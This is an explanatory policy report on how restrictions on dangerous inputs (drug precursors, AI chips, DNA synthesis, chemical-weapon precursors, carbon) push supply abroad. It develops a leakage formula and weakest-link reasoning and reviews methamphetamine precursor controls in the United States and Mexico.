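# Input controls and the countries that stay outside them

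## What input controls are, and how supply moves abroad

An input control is a legal restriction on an ingredient, component or service that someone needs to make a dangerous product. Governments use input controls instead of a ban on the product or alongside one. Methamphetamine is illegal almost everywhere, and many governments also limit sales of the cold medicines used to make it. But a law binds only the people and firms within reach of the state that passed it, while chemicals, computer chips and parcels cross borders every day in ordinary trade. If one country restricts an input and its neighbour does not, some of the production and buying may move to the neighbour. This is called jurisdictional displacement.

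Governments have tried input controls on very different goods. Methamphetamine makers rely on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two decongestants that the United States began to restrict in 1989 and Canada and Mexico in the 2000s. In 2017, UN member states began to put precursors of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, under international control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, which companies use to train large AI models. Firms that make synthetic DNA to order could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus, so some governments want them to screen orders and customers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three lists, called schedules, and its members must declare and limit what they make and trade. Carbon pricing, a charge on greenhouse gas emissions, also applies in some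 countries and not in others, though it doesn't target a drug or weapon. Economists can measure a shift in steel or cement output far better than anyone can count smuggled goods.

### Why governments go after the inputs

The finished product is often the hardest thing to find. Coca grows in the Andes, far from cocaine users in North America and Europe, so police can intercept the drug at borders and at sea. Amphetamines can be made in a kitchen in the user's own neighbourhood. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime drew this contrast in *Making drug control 'fit for purpose'* (2008). The chemicals used to make amphetamines still have to travel, and they usually start out with registered companies that have warehouses, invoices and licences they could lose. The UN's 1988 convention on drug trafficking extended international control to these chemicals.

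*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) defines a precursor as a chemical that becomes part of the final drug molecule, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. Essential chemicals, such as the potassium permanganate used to make cocaine, aid production but do not end up in the product. Governments restrict both but seldom ban them outright. Under the US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1989, firms that imported, exported, made or distributed listed chemicals had to keep sales records, report suspicious transactions and give the authorities at least 15 days' notice of large cross-border shipments, which officials could then suspend. Canada went further in 2003 by requiring unlicensed buyers of larger amounts to declare what the chemical was for.

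Producers who lose their supplier can quit, switch to a process or chemical that the rules do not cover, or get the old chemical by smuggling or theft. All of this takes time, so Giommoni expects at least a temporary break in production, followed by higher prices, lower consumption and fewer overdoses, since drug users respond to price. A control can therefore do good for a while even if producers find a way around it.

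Most of these inputs also have legitimate uses, so governments cannot simply forbid them. Pseudoephedrine clears blocked noses, and hospitals use fentanyl as an anaesthetic. Officials therefore have to tell legitimate buyers from forbidden ones. The typical failure is diversion, in which a lawfully traded input ends up with a forbidden user or is put to a forbidden use. Mexico began to cut its pseudoephedrine imports in 2005 after recognising that they exceeded what makers of legal medicines needed.

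### What happens at the border

A participating state is a country that has adopted a given control. Suppose ten countries make a chemical and nine of them restrict it. In the nine participating states, careful firms stop selling to doubtful customers, and those customers offer more for whatever they can still get. Firms in the tenth country now see more demand and higher prices, although its government has changed nothing. The UN Development Programme in Colombia described the same sequence for drug crops, in which eradication cuts supply, the price rises, and farmers elsewhere start planting (quoted in Windle and Farrell, *Popping the Balloon Effect*, 2012). Police cannot easily follow the trade abroad. Antonio Maria Costa warned when he headed UNODC that "when police stop at borders while criminals cross them freely", a state has already lost its sovereignty to the criminals.

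Higher costs on one smuggling route don't immediately push all the traffic to another. Peter Reuter, a drug policy scholar at the University of Maryland, explains the smuggler's calculation in a chapter of the LSE Expert Group on the Economics of Drug Policy's *Ending the Drug Wars* (2014). In a made-up example, moving a kilogram through country A costs 100, counting bribes, lost cargo and couriers' pay, and moving it through country B costs 130. A crackdown in A that adds 20 moves nothing, because A is still cheaper at 120. A crackdown that adds 50 sends the traffic to B. The smuggler then pays 30 more than before, so the crackdown hurts the trade even if all of it relocates. Reuter adds that traffickers may switch late or only in part, because knowing which colonels in A keep their word is valuable and doesn't help them in B.

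Price alone does not explain where the trade ends up. Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon*, studied a programme that the United States backed from the late 1980s to 2001 to stop drug flights in South America. During that period, coca growing moved from Peru to Colombia. He attributes this shift to selective American pressure, an industry of many small units that could adapt quickly, and weak police and armed forces in the region. He also insists that the programme was only one cause among several. Of these conditions, selective pressure matters most for input controls, because a control that only some countries adopt is inherently selective.

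### Four things that can move

Production itself may move abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), sellers in China shipped finished fentanyl directly to American buyers until 2019, when China put the whole drug class under control. Those shipments then almost stopped, and production for the US market is now concentrated in Mexico.

Sometimes the maker stays in its own country and buys the input abroad. A laboratory in a country that requires DNA firms to screen orders can send its order to a foreign firm that does not screen. The laboratory's own government inspectors may see only a small parcel.

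A shipment's route can change while the seller and buyer stay where they are. Transshipment means sending goods through a third country on the way to their destination, and it can be worthwhile even though it adds a border. In Reuter's example, a plane from Bogotá to New York will probably be searched intensely, while the same trip through Santiago, Chile, draws less scrutiny even with two customs inspections.

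Reuter's clearest case concerns cocaine, a product rather than an input, but the same logic applies. In December 2003 the Dutch government began to search every suspected passenger on flights from the Netherlands Antilles to Amsterdam. Officers caught 343 couriers in the first quarter of 2004, 483 in the second and only 17 in the third quarter of 2006. Meanwhile, cocaine seizures in Africa, most of them in West Africa, rose from 1.1 tons in 2003 to 5.5 tons in 2007. The main source was Venezuela, as it had been for the Antilles. The timing and the shared source are consistent with the trade having moved from the Antilles to West Africa, but Reuter says nobody can offer much more evidence than that without interviews with traffickers.

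Buyers can also use an input in another country without importing it. A company in Shanghai that cannot import a restricted AI chip may rent time on the same chip in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, send its data over the network and get a trained model back. No goods cross the border for customs officers to inspect, and the data centre's operator may be the only party with a record of the customer. Chemicals cannot be used remotely in this way, which is one reason to be careful about applying lessons from drug control to computing.

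### Three kinds of outsider

A state participates effectively when it has adopted a control and has the laws, staff and will to enforce it. By this measure, many countries that signed the treaty are still outside the controls.

Some states refuse to adopt controls. North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and some governments set no carbon price. These refusals are at least visible, so other governments can monitor the states involved, bargain with them or penalise trade with them.

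Other states, such as Guinea-Bissau, have signed the UN drug treaties but cannot enforce them. Guinea-Bissau is tiny and very poor, and by Reuter's account it has no police or military capacity to deal with smugglers, who can easily corrupt its government. Traffickers started landing large shipments there once the Antilles route closed. One seizure in 2007 came to three quarters of a ton, and observers believed that an even larger part of the shipment got away. Pressure on such a government achieves little unless somebody also pays for police, customs officers and laboratories.

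Other states tolerate the trade because it brings in money. Reuter describes Venezuela's government in the years before 2014 as more tolerant of cocaine than its neighbour Colombia's. The money need not go to officials. According to *Between Politics and Reason*, the drug business has wide backing because it provides wages for low-level workers and supports the economies of regions and even whole countries. Income from lawful inputs is even more respectable, since a port earns fees and a chemical plant employs people whether or not the final buyer is honest.

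Some governments are hard to classify. By June 2025 China had controlled every fentanyl precursor on the international list, as its treaty obligations required. The US State Department still judged Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" that year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department also complained that Beijing had in many instances not acted against companies selling chemicals that were not on the list. That part of the complaint is about what the list covers, not how China enforces it. The State Department is itself a party to the dispute, and China's government blames American demand.

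*Do No Harm*, an essay in The American Interest on US drug policy abroad, says that "few" states are both willing and able to act against production or trafficking, and concludes that Washington should concentrate its help on them. It also warns that when the trade moves, the new host may suffer more than the old one gained. The Dutch crackdown seems to be an example, since it eased the problem at Amsterdam's airport but, in Reuter's judgement, did serious harm to West African development.

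### Balloon, waterbed, leakage

The effect was named before it was well measured. In 1988 Ethan Nadelmann, an American political scientist, described a "push-down/pop-up" factor, in which production that governments push down in one place pops up in another. The balloon became the lasting image. In February 1992 a House subcommittee under Charles Schumer published a study of the first Bush administration's anti-cocaine programme in the Andes, subtitled "Squeezing a Balloon", just before the president met Latin American leaders in San Antonio. Reason's *Bursting the Balloon*, a short magazine notice of the study, highlights its claim that the land fit for growing coca is "virtually limitless". Later writers added other images. *Displacement effects of supply‐reduction policies in Latin America* (Garzon Vergara, 2016) uses "balloon" for the activity that moves and "cockroach" for criminal groups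 that scatter to new territory.

By 2008 UNODC was using the phrase "balloon effect" about its own system. It described opium production moving from China to the Golden Triangle, the poppy-growing borderlands of Myanmar, Laos and Thailand, and later from Turkey, Iran and Pakistan to Afghanistan. It added that the swelling elsewhere "may well be accompanied by an overall reduction", a qualification that critics of drug control tend to leave out. World opium production in 2007 was some 70 per cent lower than a century earlier. That figure comes from the office responsible for the system, and many other things could have contributed to the fall, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that controls only move a fixed amount of production around.

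Windle and Farrell object to the balloon metaphor because a squeezed balloon loses no air, so anyone who uses it assumes that enforcement achieves nothing. They point to the costs of forced relocation and to an opposite effect, the diffusion of benefits, in which a crackdown in one place makes traffickers elsewhere more cautious. If inspectors start tracking precursors at one port, smugglers may divert shipments to a second port, or they may ship less through both. Reuter offers Mexico as a possible counter-example, since its campaign against trafficking organisations from the end of 2006 seems to have moved some activities to Central America without any large shift of routes. He thinks there is at least some truth in the balloon effect, but acknowledges that the data are poor. For 2007, US officials estimated that 70 per cent of Europe's cocaine passed through West Africa, while UNODC estimated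 25 per cent.

The waterbed analogy comes from European climate policy. The EU's emissions trading system caps total emissions from power stations and industry and lets firms trade allowances. If Germany closes a coal plant, the plant's unused allowances can go to a firm in another country, which then emits the same amount. Sandbag's *Puncturing the waterbed myth* (2016) explains the analogy but argues that it did not hold, because the system had a large surplus of allowances and the long-run supply was not really fixed. Clean Energy Wire's *National climate measures and European emission trading* describes a later reform meant to prevent the effect. The effect is between members that share one cap, so it would exist even if every country had joined.

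Leakage is the production that moves to non-members when members cut theirs. The term came into use in the early 1990s, when economists began to model carbon taxes that only some countries adopt. Its advantage over the balloon metaphor is that it can be measured, as the share of a cut inside the regime that reappears outside, which may be, for example, 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

A single country can undermine a nearly universal control regime if it can supply everyone and cannot or will not enforce the rules, so counting members does not show how close to universal a regime must be. In 2008 the 1988 drug convention had 182 parties, about 94 per cent of all countries, yet UNODC warned that unilateral action by one party might compromise the whole system. Afghanistan, a party to the convention, was then the world's leading producer of opium and heroin. Where only a handful of firms can make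 the input, as with the most advanced AI chips, a few governments could cover nearly all manufacturing, and the gaps would be among buyers and intermediaries.

How much it matters that supply moves abroad depends on what a government wants from the control. Windle and Farrell retell a story about a Western European interior minister whose adviser warned him that preventing crime in one place might only move it elsewhere. "Try to displace it as far as the border", he replied. Moving the problem abroad may satisfy a minister worried about street crime, but it does much less for one worried about a nerve agent or an engineered virus, because the product can come back across the border.

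## Calculating how much of a blocked supply reappears elsewhere

When a control raises the world price of an input, producers outside the regime make more of it and buyers use less. The leakage rate, the share of a cut that outsiders replace, depends on how strongly those producers react compared with buyers. In an example from Sayer (2015), *The influencing factors on carbon leakage rates of unilateral climate policy*, the leakage rate is 40 per cent, so countries that cut their emissions by 100 million tons cause 40 million tons of extra emissions elsewhere. Global emissions therefore fall by only 60 million tons.

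Blocked supply can reappear abroad without any company moving a plant there. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, modelled the world's steel and aluminium markets plant by plant. In their simulation, a carbon tax in only the EU and the UK lowers world supply and raises prices, so existing plants in countries without a tax produce and emit more.

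### The formula

Coverage, written s, is the share of world supply that comes from participating states. If they make 95 of every 100 tonnes, s is 0.95 and the outsiders' share, 1 − s, is 0.05.

The other two quantities are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. The outsiders' supply elasticity, e, measures how much more they produce as the price rises. If e is 2, they produce 20 per cent more when the price rises by 10 per cent. The demand elasticity, n, measures how much less buyers take. If n is 0.5, buyers take 5 per cent less after the same price rise. Economists usually write the demand elasticity as a negative number, since purchases fall when prices rise, but here n is written without the minus sign.

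Suppose the world makes and buys 1,000 tonnes of a chemical a year. Coverage is 60 per cent, so outsiders make 400 tonnes. The elasticity of outsiders' supply, e, is 2, and the elasticity of demand, n, is 0.5. The participating states cut their output by 10 tonnes and hold it there. If the price rose by 1 per cent, outsiders would make 8 tonnes more and buyers would buy 5 tonnes less, which would fill a gap of 13 tonnes. The gap is only 10 tonnes, so the price rises by 10/13 of 1 per cent, or about 0.77 per cent. Outsiders therefore make about 6.2 tonnes more and buyers buy about 3.8 tonnes less. The leakage rate is 6.2 out of 10, or 62 per cent.

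The size of the cut drops out of the answer, as long as it is small. For every 1 per cent on the price, outsiders add (1 − s)e per cent of world supply and buyers give up n per cent. The outsiders' part of the whole adjustment is therefore:

Leakage = (1 − s)e / ((1 − s)e + n)

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives a more general version for oil. It uses a single world supply elasticity, an average across producers weighted by output. If participating states hold their output at the lower level, they add nothing to that average, and it falls to (1 − s)e. If a government restricts some of its firms and lets their domestic competitors expand, those competitors replace part of the missing supply, and the formula above does not count this replacement.

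Leakage is zero if outsiders cannot increase production. It is 100 per cent if buyers take the same amount at any price, or if outsiders can supply any amount without a price rise. Prest and colleagues consider both routes to 100 per cent implausible for oil. They were responding to an argument for American drilling, that other producers replace every barrel kept off the market. In nearly 99 per cent of their 1.53 million simulations, keeping a barrel off the market lowered emissions. Their central estimates put the net saving at 40 to 50 per cent of the barrel's own emissions. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026) found a similar range for oil taxation. If only the OECD countries, mostly rich ones, took part, extra production elsewhere would offset 47 to 73 per cent of the reduction in the medium term.

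### Small outsiders that can grow fast

Leakage falls as more countries join, but how quickly it falls depends on e. With n at 0.5, the formula gives these rates:

| Coverage | Leakage if e = 2 | Leakage if e = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 50% |
| 99% | 4% | 17% |

Outsiders with 5 per cent of world supply replace a sixth of the cut in one case and half of it in the other. The outsiders' share and their supply elasticity affect leakage only through their product. Outsiders with 1 per cent of supply and an elasticity of 10 replace as much of the cut as outsiders with 5 per cent and an elasticity of 2. Leakage reaches one half when the product equals the demand elasticity.

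An average elasticity can also hide the fact that one country causes all the leakage. Suppose five outsiders each make 1 per cent of the world's supply. Four are running at full capacity, so their elasticity is zero. The fifth has idle reactors and an elasticity of 50, so a 1 per cent price rise increases its output by half. The average elasticity is 10, and leakage is 50 per cent. Leakage would stay at 50 per cent if any of the first four joined the control, but would drop to zero if the fifth joined and enforced it, at least until another outsider built more capacity.

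These calculations work only if coverage means effective participation. Suppose that states making 99 per cent of an input have signed a treaty, but signatories with 4 per cent of world supply cannot enforce it, and their producers respond to price just as outsiders do. Real coverage is then 95 per cent. With an elasticity of 10, leakage is 50 per cent, compared with the 17 per cent calculated by counting every signatory as covered.

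Each new member lowers the leakage rate but makes staying out more profitable for the rest, because fewer outsiders are left to fill the gap and the price rises further. With e at 2 and n at 0.5, a cut of 1 per cent of world supply raises the price by about 0.8 per cent at 60 per cent coverage, 1.7 per cent at 95 per cent and 1.9 per cent at 99 per cent. Clausing and colleagues found that, in steel and aluminium, countries without a carbon tax gain overall when other countries tax carbon, because higher prices help their producers more than they hurt their consumers.

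If participating states instead cut their purchases, the world price falls and outsiders buy more. In the formula, s then becomes the members' share of buying, n and e swap places, and e covers all the world's sellers. If members do 60 per cent of the buying, the supply elasticity is 10 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, leakage is only about 2 per cent. Sellers who expand easily also contract easily, so the price barely drops and outsiders have little reason to buy more. Sayer notes that leakage is 100 per cent if supply does not respond to price at all. Where producers abroad can expand quickly, a government that can reduce demand will therefore lose less of its effort to other countries than one that only restricts sales.

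### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds for a small cut, but many input controls aim to cut off forbidden buyers entirely. As outsiders expand, their share of the market grows, so they replace a larger share of each further tonne blocked. Suppose the participating states make 95 per cent of the input and stop selling altogether, while e stays at 10 and n at 0.5. The price would rise by about a third. The outsiders would grow to about 17 times their old size and replace 86 per cent of the blocked supply, compared with the formula's 50 per cent. Few industries could grow that much without expansion becoming harder, so the real figure would probably be lower. Still, if outsiders have room to grow, a ban would work less well than the table's percentages suggest.

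Producers outside the control also need time to expand. A chemical producer abroad may have to build a plant, hire staff and find customers. Short-run elasticities describe reactions within a few months. For oil, these estimates are small and often indistinguishable from zero, because neither producers nor drivers have had time to adjust, so Prest and colleagues use long-run values. At 95 per cent coverage, with n at 0.5, an elasticity of 0.1 in the first months means leakage of 1 per cent. If new plants later raise the elasticity to 10, leakage reaches 50 per cent. An evaluation after six months could therefore greatly overstate the control's lasting effect.

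Outsiders respond only to the part of a price rise that reaches them. If smuggling costs absorb half of the rise, leakage at 95 per cent coverage and an elasticity of 10 falls from 50 to 33 per cent. A small price rise may shift no traffic at all, as in Reuter's example of the two smuggling routes. The formula uses smooth curves, so it predicts a small shift after any price rise.

Fixed costs produce similar jumps. A new reactor or a trustworthy contact in a port costs about the same whether one tonne passes through or a hundred. Outsiders may do nothing until the price covers that cost, then add a whole plant's output at once. The plant may keep running after the price falls, since its owner has already paid for it.

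Buyers differ too, and n is an average over all of them. A drug producer who competes on price will probably buy less when a precursor becomes expensive, but someone who wants a few litres of a chemical to make a poison will probably pay almost anything. With e at 2 and coverage at 99 per cent, lowering n from 0.5 to 0.05 raises leakage from 4 to 29 per cent. A control stops a buyer who needs a fixed quantity only if too little still gets through, and even an accurate leakage percentage is not enough to determine that.

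Some buyers switch from the controlled input to another one, and the formula counts this as a success. Prest and colleagues work through the equivalent problem for oil. If electric cars became so good that drivers abandoned petrol at the slightest price rise, leakage in the oil market would be zero, but the cars would still need electricity, and some power stations burn fossil fuels. They estimate that an electric car causes roughly a quarter to a third of a petrol car's emissions per mile, so switching still avoids most of the emissions. By contrast, a methamphetamine producer who changes to an uncontrolled precursor may make just as much of the drug as before, so a control on one chemical could have a leakage rate of zero and no effect on the drug supply.

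The formula also treats coverage as fixed, although governments can change it. According to Clausing and colleagues, a border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches the domestic carbon price, reduces what outsiders gain from staying out. It also gives them a reason to set their own carbon price, because their exporters pay the same total either way, but with a domestic price the money goes to their own government. Coverage can also shrink if the higher price tempts officials in a participating state to stop checking.

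Nobody can observe leakage directly, even in a lawful market. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more, no record connects the two events. Prest and colleagues therefore draw their elasticities from many earlier studies and vary them. Price data for illegal precursor markets are far poorer than for oil, so the formula is much more useful there for working out which facts about the outsiders matter, above all how fast they could expand, than for forecasting.

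### The sum of efforts and the weakest participant

A leakage rate counts every tonne equally. This works well for carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it comes from, but poorly for a virus, because one release can be enough to cause an outbreak. Economists make this distinction in the theory of public goods, such as clean air or peace, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them.

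Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, put the two cases into symbols. In the ordinary case, the total X is the sum of everyone's contributions, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …. In the weakest-link case, X equals the smallest single contribution. The usual example is a low-lying island where each landowner maintains one stretch of the dyke, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the others are.

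Hirshleifer also described cases between the simple sum and the weakest link. These can be calculated by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplying each by a weight, and adding the results. If every weight is 1, the result is the simple sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of zero, the result is the weakest link. If the weights decline from the smallest contribution to the largest, the smallest contributions matter most, but the others still matter somewhat.

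When efforts add up, each person can do less as others do more. On the island, nobody gains by building higher than the neighbour and nobody wants to be the low point, so two neighbours both build to the height the less eager one prefers. Hirshleifer showed that this is still lower than the height that would be best for the two together. The more eager neighbour cannot make up the difference by raising his own stretch, so he has to help, pay or persuade the other.

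Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the distinction to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total of all countries' cuts. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again from there. Barrett argues that a treaty can help with the first kind of good but may be the wrong instrument for the second, which needs every country to take part, because states are free to stay out of treaties. He thinks this may explain an unusual rule at the World Health Organization. Regulations that its assembly adopts bind every member that does not explicitly reject them, though each government is still free to do so.

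In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett models vaccination as a weakest-link problem and finds that coordination is not always enough to solve it. To stop a disease spreading, every country must vaccinate a certain share of its population, and a high world average does not help. The share is about 83 per cent for polio, where one case infects around six others in a population without immunity. Economists often expect weakest-link problems to be easier, because each country has a good reason to do its part once it knows that all the others will. But the last country weighs only its own benefit from completing eradication, and its neighbours' vaccinations already partly protect its people, which weakens its reason to act. Somebody may therefore have to enforce eradication even when it would benefit the world as a whole.

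The last country outside an input control has less incentive to join than the last country with a disease has to eliminate it. A government that eliminates smallpox at home protects its own citizens and can stop vaccinating, but one that shuts down its exporters of a controlled chemical gives up income when the price is highest, and many of the people it protects live abroad.

Some weak links are willing to act but lack the means. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, explains that several countries could not eliminate smallpox without outside help. He estimates that the worldwide benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the costs; his earlier estimate was about 90 times. Yet in the first seven years of the campaign, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. If rich countries were that slow to pay for ending smallpox, there is little reason to assume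 that they will readily pay for customs laboratories in a country like Guinea-Bissau.

Few input controls fit either case exactly. Methamphetamine is close to the sum, since each kilogram not made prevents some harm to users. Nerve agents and engineered viruses are closer to the weakest link, because one careless supplier could be enough to make an attack possible. But the buyer still has to find that supplier, get the goods home and know how to use them, and police may intervene at any of these steps. Hirshleifer's declining weights describe this better than his pure weakest link. Barrett classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Each government gets only a fraction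 of the benefit of prevention and cannot rely on the others to stop an attack.

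## Methamphetamine precursors in the United States, Mexico, India and China

Methamphetamine is the best-studied case of supply shifting in response to an input control. Between 1989 and 2008 the United States and Mexico tightened their rules on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine about a dozen times, and researchers compared hospital admissions, arrests, prices and laboratory seizures before and after most of these changes. Several of the controls cut supply sharply. The market then recovered, usually within two years, as makers found new suppliers or production moved to another country.

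### Two suppliers in 1995

Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine looked like a good target because few companies made them. An investigation by the Portland Oregonian, summarised in Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, counted nine factories worldwide. The first American law, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1989, applied to wholesalers. After it took effect, methamphetamine hospital admissions in California fell by 35 per cent, according to *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review by Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray. Arrests fell too, and the effects lasted up to three years.

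The Act did not require distributors of medicines in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient to keep records or report sales. Congress closed this gap with a further law, which also let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the precursors used by American methamphetamine makers.

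Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity dropped from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and the share of arrested people testing positive by 55 per cent. Admissions for cocaine and heroin did not change, so a general decline in drug use cannot explain the result, and users do not seem to have switched to those drugs. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

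Prices returned to normal after four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. This fits the difference between short-run and long-run leakage, since other suppliers could not replace half the market at once but could in a year and a half. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributed the drop to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and doubted that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin.

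The evidence for 1995 is a little weaker than it looks. Giommoni and colleagues count the new law and the closure of the suppliers as two separate successes. Other researchers credited the law with cutting hospital admissions by 48 per cent in California, 52 per cent in Nevada and 71 per cent in Arizona. But the law and the closures both happened in 1995, so these studies probably measured much the same drop.

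### Fewer American laboratories, more Mexican methamphetamine

Congress tightened the wholesale rules again in 1996 and 1997. James Cunningham, a researcher at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues noticed an early sign of foreign supply at this time. The number of patients in California who smoked methamphetamine rose by 40 per cent after the 1996 rules, and smoking had long been associated with Mexican-made methamphetamine.

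Small-scale makers were buying cold medicine over the counter, so states then began to limit its sale, and a federal law set national limits in 2006. By December 2009, 45 states had restrictions stricter than the federal ones. Because the states acted at different times, economists could compare states with and without a law. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimated in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that the laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. They found no change in consumption, arrests or price.

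Some states went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, including Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010. The economist Scott Cunningham and his co-authors Finlay and Stoecker found that laboratory seizures in Mississippi fell by 77 per cent but the price of the drug did not change. They concluded that production may have moved out of the state.

Freylejer and Orr (2023) measured how much methamphetamine production had shifted to Mexico, using the different dates of precursor laws in 39 states. According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary, they estimated that the laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Mexican producers did not face that extra cost. The imported share of the market rose from about 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent in areas near the border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the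 areas farthest from it. The imports offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that the laws would otherwise have caused.

These figures also suggest that leakage was close to 100 per cent. If Americans used as much methamphetamine as before, as Dobkin and colleagues found, other producers replaced nearly everything the closed laboratories had made. The true rate could be somewhat lower, since a modest fall in use might not show up in treatment and arrest records.

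The largest American laboratories had been disappearing for other reasons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US law spur Mexico's meth sales?* cites UNODC figures showing a 92 per cent decline in large-capacity laboratories from 2001 to 2007, while seizures along the Mexican border rose sharply. The decline began before most of the shop laws, and big producers did not get their ingredients from pharmacies. The earlier wholesale controls and the growth of Mexican trafficking organisations are more likely causes.

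Police and the DEA also count smaller finds, including dumpsites and equipment. Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market* gives a total of almost 24,000 such incidents in 2004. There were 15,256 in 2010 and 3,036 in 2017. The supply of the drug grew over the same period. Imports from Mexico were purer and cheaper than what Americans made at home, and the number of methamphetamine samples that US authorities seized rose by 75 per cent between 2014 and 2019, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. Some small producers probably stopped because they could no longer get enough medicine, and others because cheap imports made their work pointless, but the incident count doesn't show how many stopped for each reason. Either way, fewer houses burned down or filled with toxic waste, which benefited the neighbours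 even if users could still buy as much as before.

### Mexico's limits and ban

By the mid-2000s Mexico was the main source of the methamphetamine that Americans used, so Mexican controls mattered more to the American market than further American ones. Mexico cut pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, restricted distribution in 2006, required prescriptions in 2007 and banned imports of both ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008. Medical Xpress' *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions* (2010) describes Mexico as the first country in North America to go that far. In 2007 the Mexican authorities also closed a pharmaceutical company that had been diverting the chemicals.

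James Cunningham and his colleagues tracked how many people voluntarily entered treatment for methamphetamine in Mexico and neighbouring Texas. Admissions for alcohol, cocaine and heroin, which they used as a comparison, changed little or not at all. The results below are for methamphetamine.

| Measure | Admissions in Mexico | Admissions in Texas | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import limits, November 2005 | −12% | about −12% | one year |
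| Closure of the company, 2007 | −56% | −48% | until 2008 |
| Prescription rule, September 2007 | no change | no change | |
| Import ban, 2008 | −15% | no change | to the end of the data in 2009 |

Closing a single company in Mexico had far more effect than any of the rules, just as closing two suppliers had in the United States in 1995. A rule makes the chemical harder to divert for everybody, but a closure removes a source that traffickers already depend on. The ban may have added so little because it came a year after the closure, when less was left to divert from Mexico's factories and pharmacies and traffickers had already started looking abroad.

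National surveys also show a fall in use after the company closed. The number of Americans who reported using methamphetamine in the past month dropped by 45 per cent, and the number who reported using it in the past year dropped by 35 per cent. Use had only partly recovered by 2013. These figures are weaker evidence than the treatment data, because the American shop laws were also new at the time and general household surveys tend to miss the heaviest users.

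*Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, examined the types of methamphetamine seized in the United States after Mexico restricted ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the two chemicals that yield the most potent type. That type's presence among seizures fell by 62 per cent after the first restrictions in January 2005, fell again after the import limits that November, and partly recovered in 2006. Large producers in Mexico were turning to a production method that needs neither chemical.

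### From India and China by way of other continents

Mexican methamphetamine production fell in 2007 and early 2008, and the American price peaked in 2007. According to the US Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*, the trafficking organisations had adapted by late 2008. They bought ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in China and India and moved them to Mexico through Central Africa, Europe and South America. They also imported chemicals that Mexico did not yet regulate. Seizures at the border rose again, and the American price fell through 2008 and 2009.

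The detour must have added some costs in freight, bribes and lost cargo. Since the price of the finished drug fell anyway, these costs were probably small compared with what methamphetamine sells for. The department's account, an intelligence assessment based on seizures and police reports, lists the routes but gives no amounts for them, so it doesn't show whether most of the new ephedrine came through Africa or Europe.

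Some production also moved back into the United States. When Mexican supply fell in 2007 and 2008, American users and dealers made more themselves, and organised groups bought cold medicine from many shops to supply the laboratories. Most of these laboratories were small, but large ones in California also grew in number and size. American output did not drop when Mexican output recovered in 2009. For a short time, the United States, which was outside Mexico's controls, replaced part of the lost Mexican supply, even though its own retail rules were stricter than ever before.

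India and China were in a different position from Mexico. Both have large lawful chemical and pharmaceutical industries, and an exporter there might see nothing unusual in an order from a medicine company in Africa. Diversion could happen after the goods arrived. To catch it, the exporting government needed to know whether the buyer was real, and only the importing country's government could easily find that out.

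### Fourteen successes in 37 attempts

Giommoni and colleagues searched 13 databases for studies of precursor controls and kept only those that tracked an outcome over time or compared places with and without a control. They found 26 studies covering 37 interventions, mostly about methamphetamine and mostly in the United States. They judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

The results differ by the point at which governments intervened. Both company closures worked, as did 5 of the 10 wholesale rules, but only 7 of the 25 retail rules did. Even that count overstates the retail rules' success, because some of the seven reduced only laboratory seizures and did not affect the drug's price. New Zealand seems to have drawn a similar distinction in 2024, when it let pharmacists sell pseudoephedrine cold medicines without a prescription again but kept its border restrictions.

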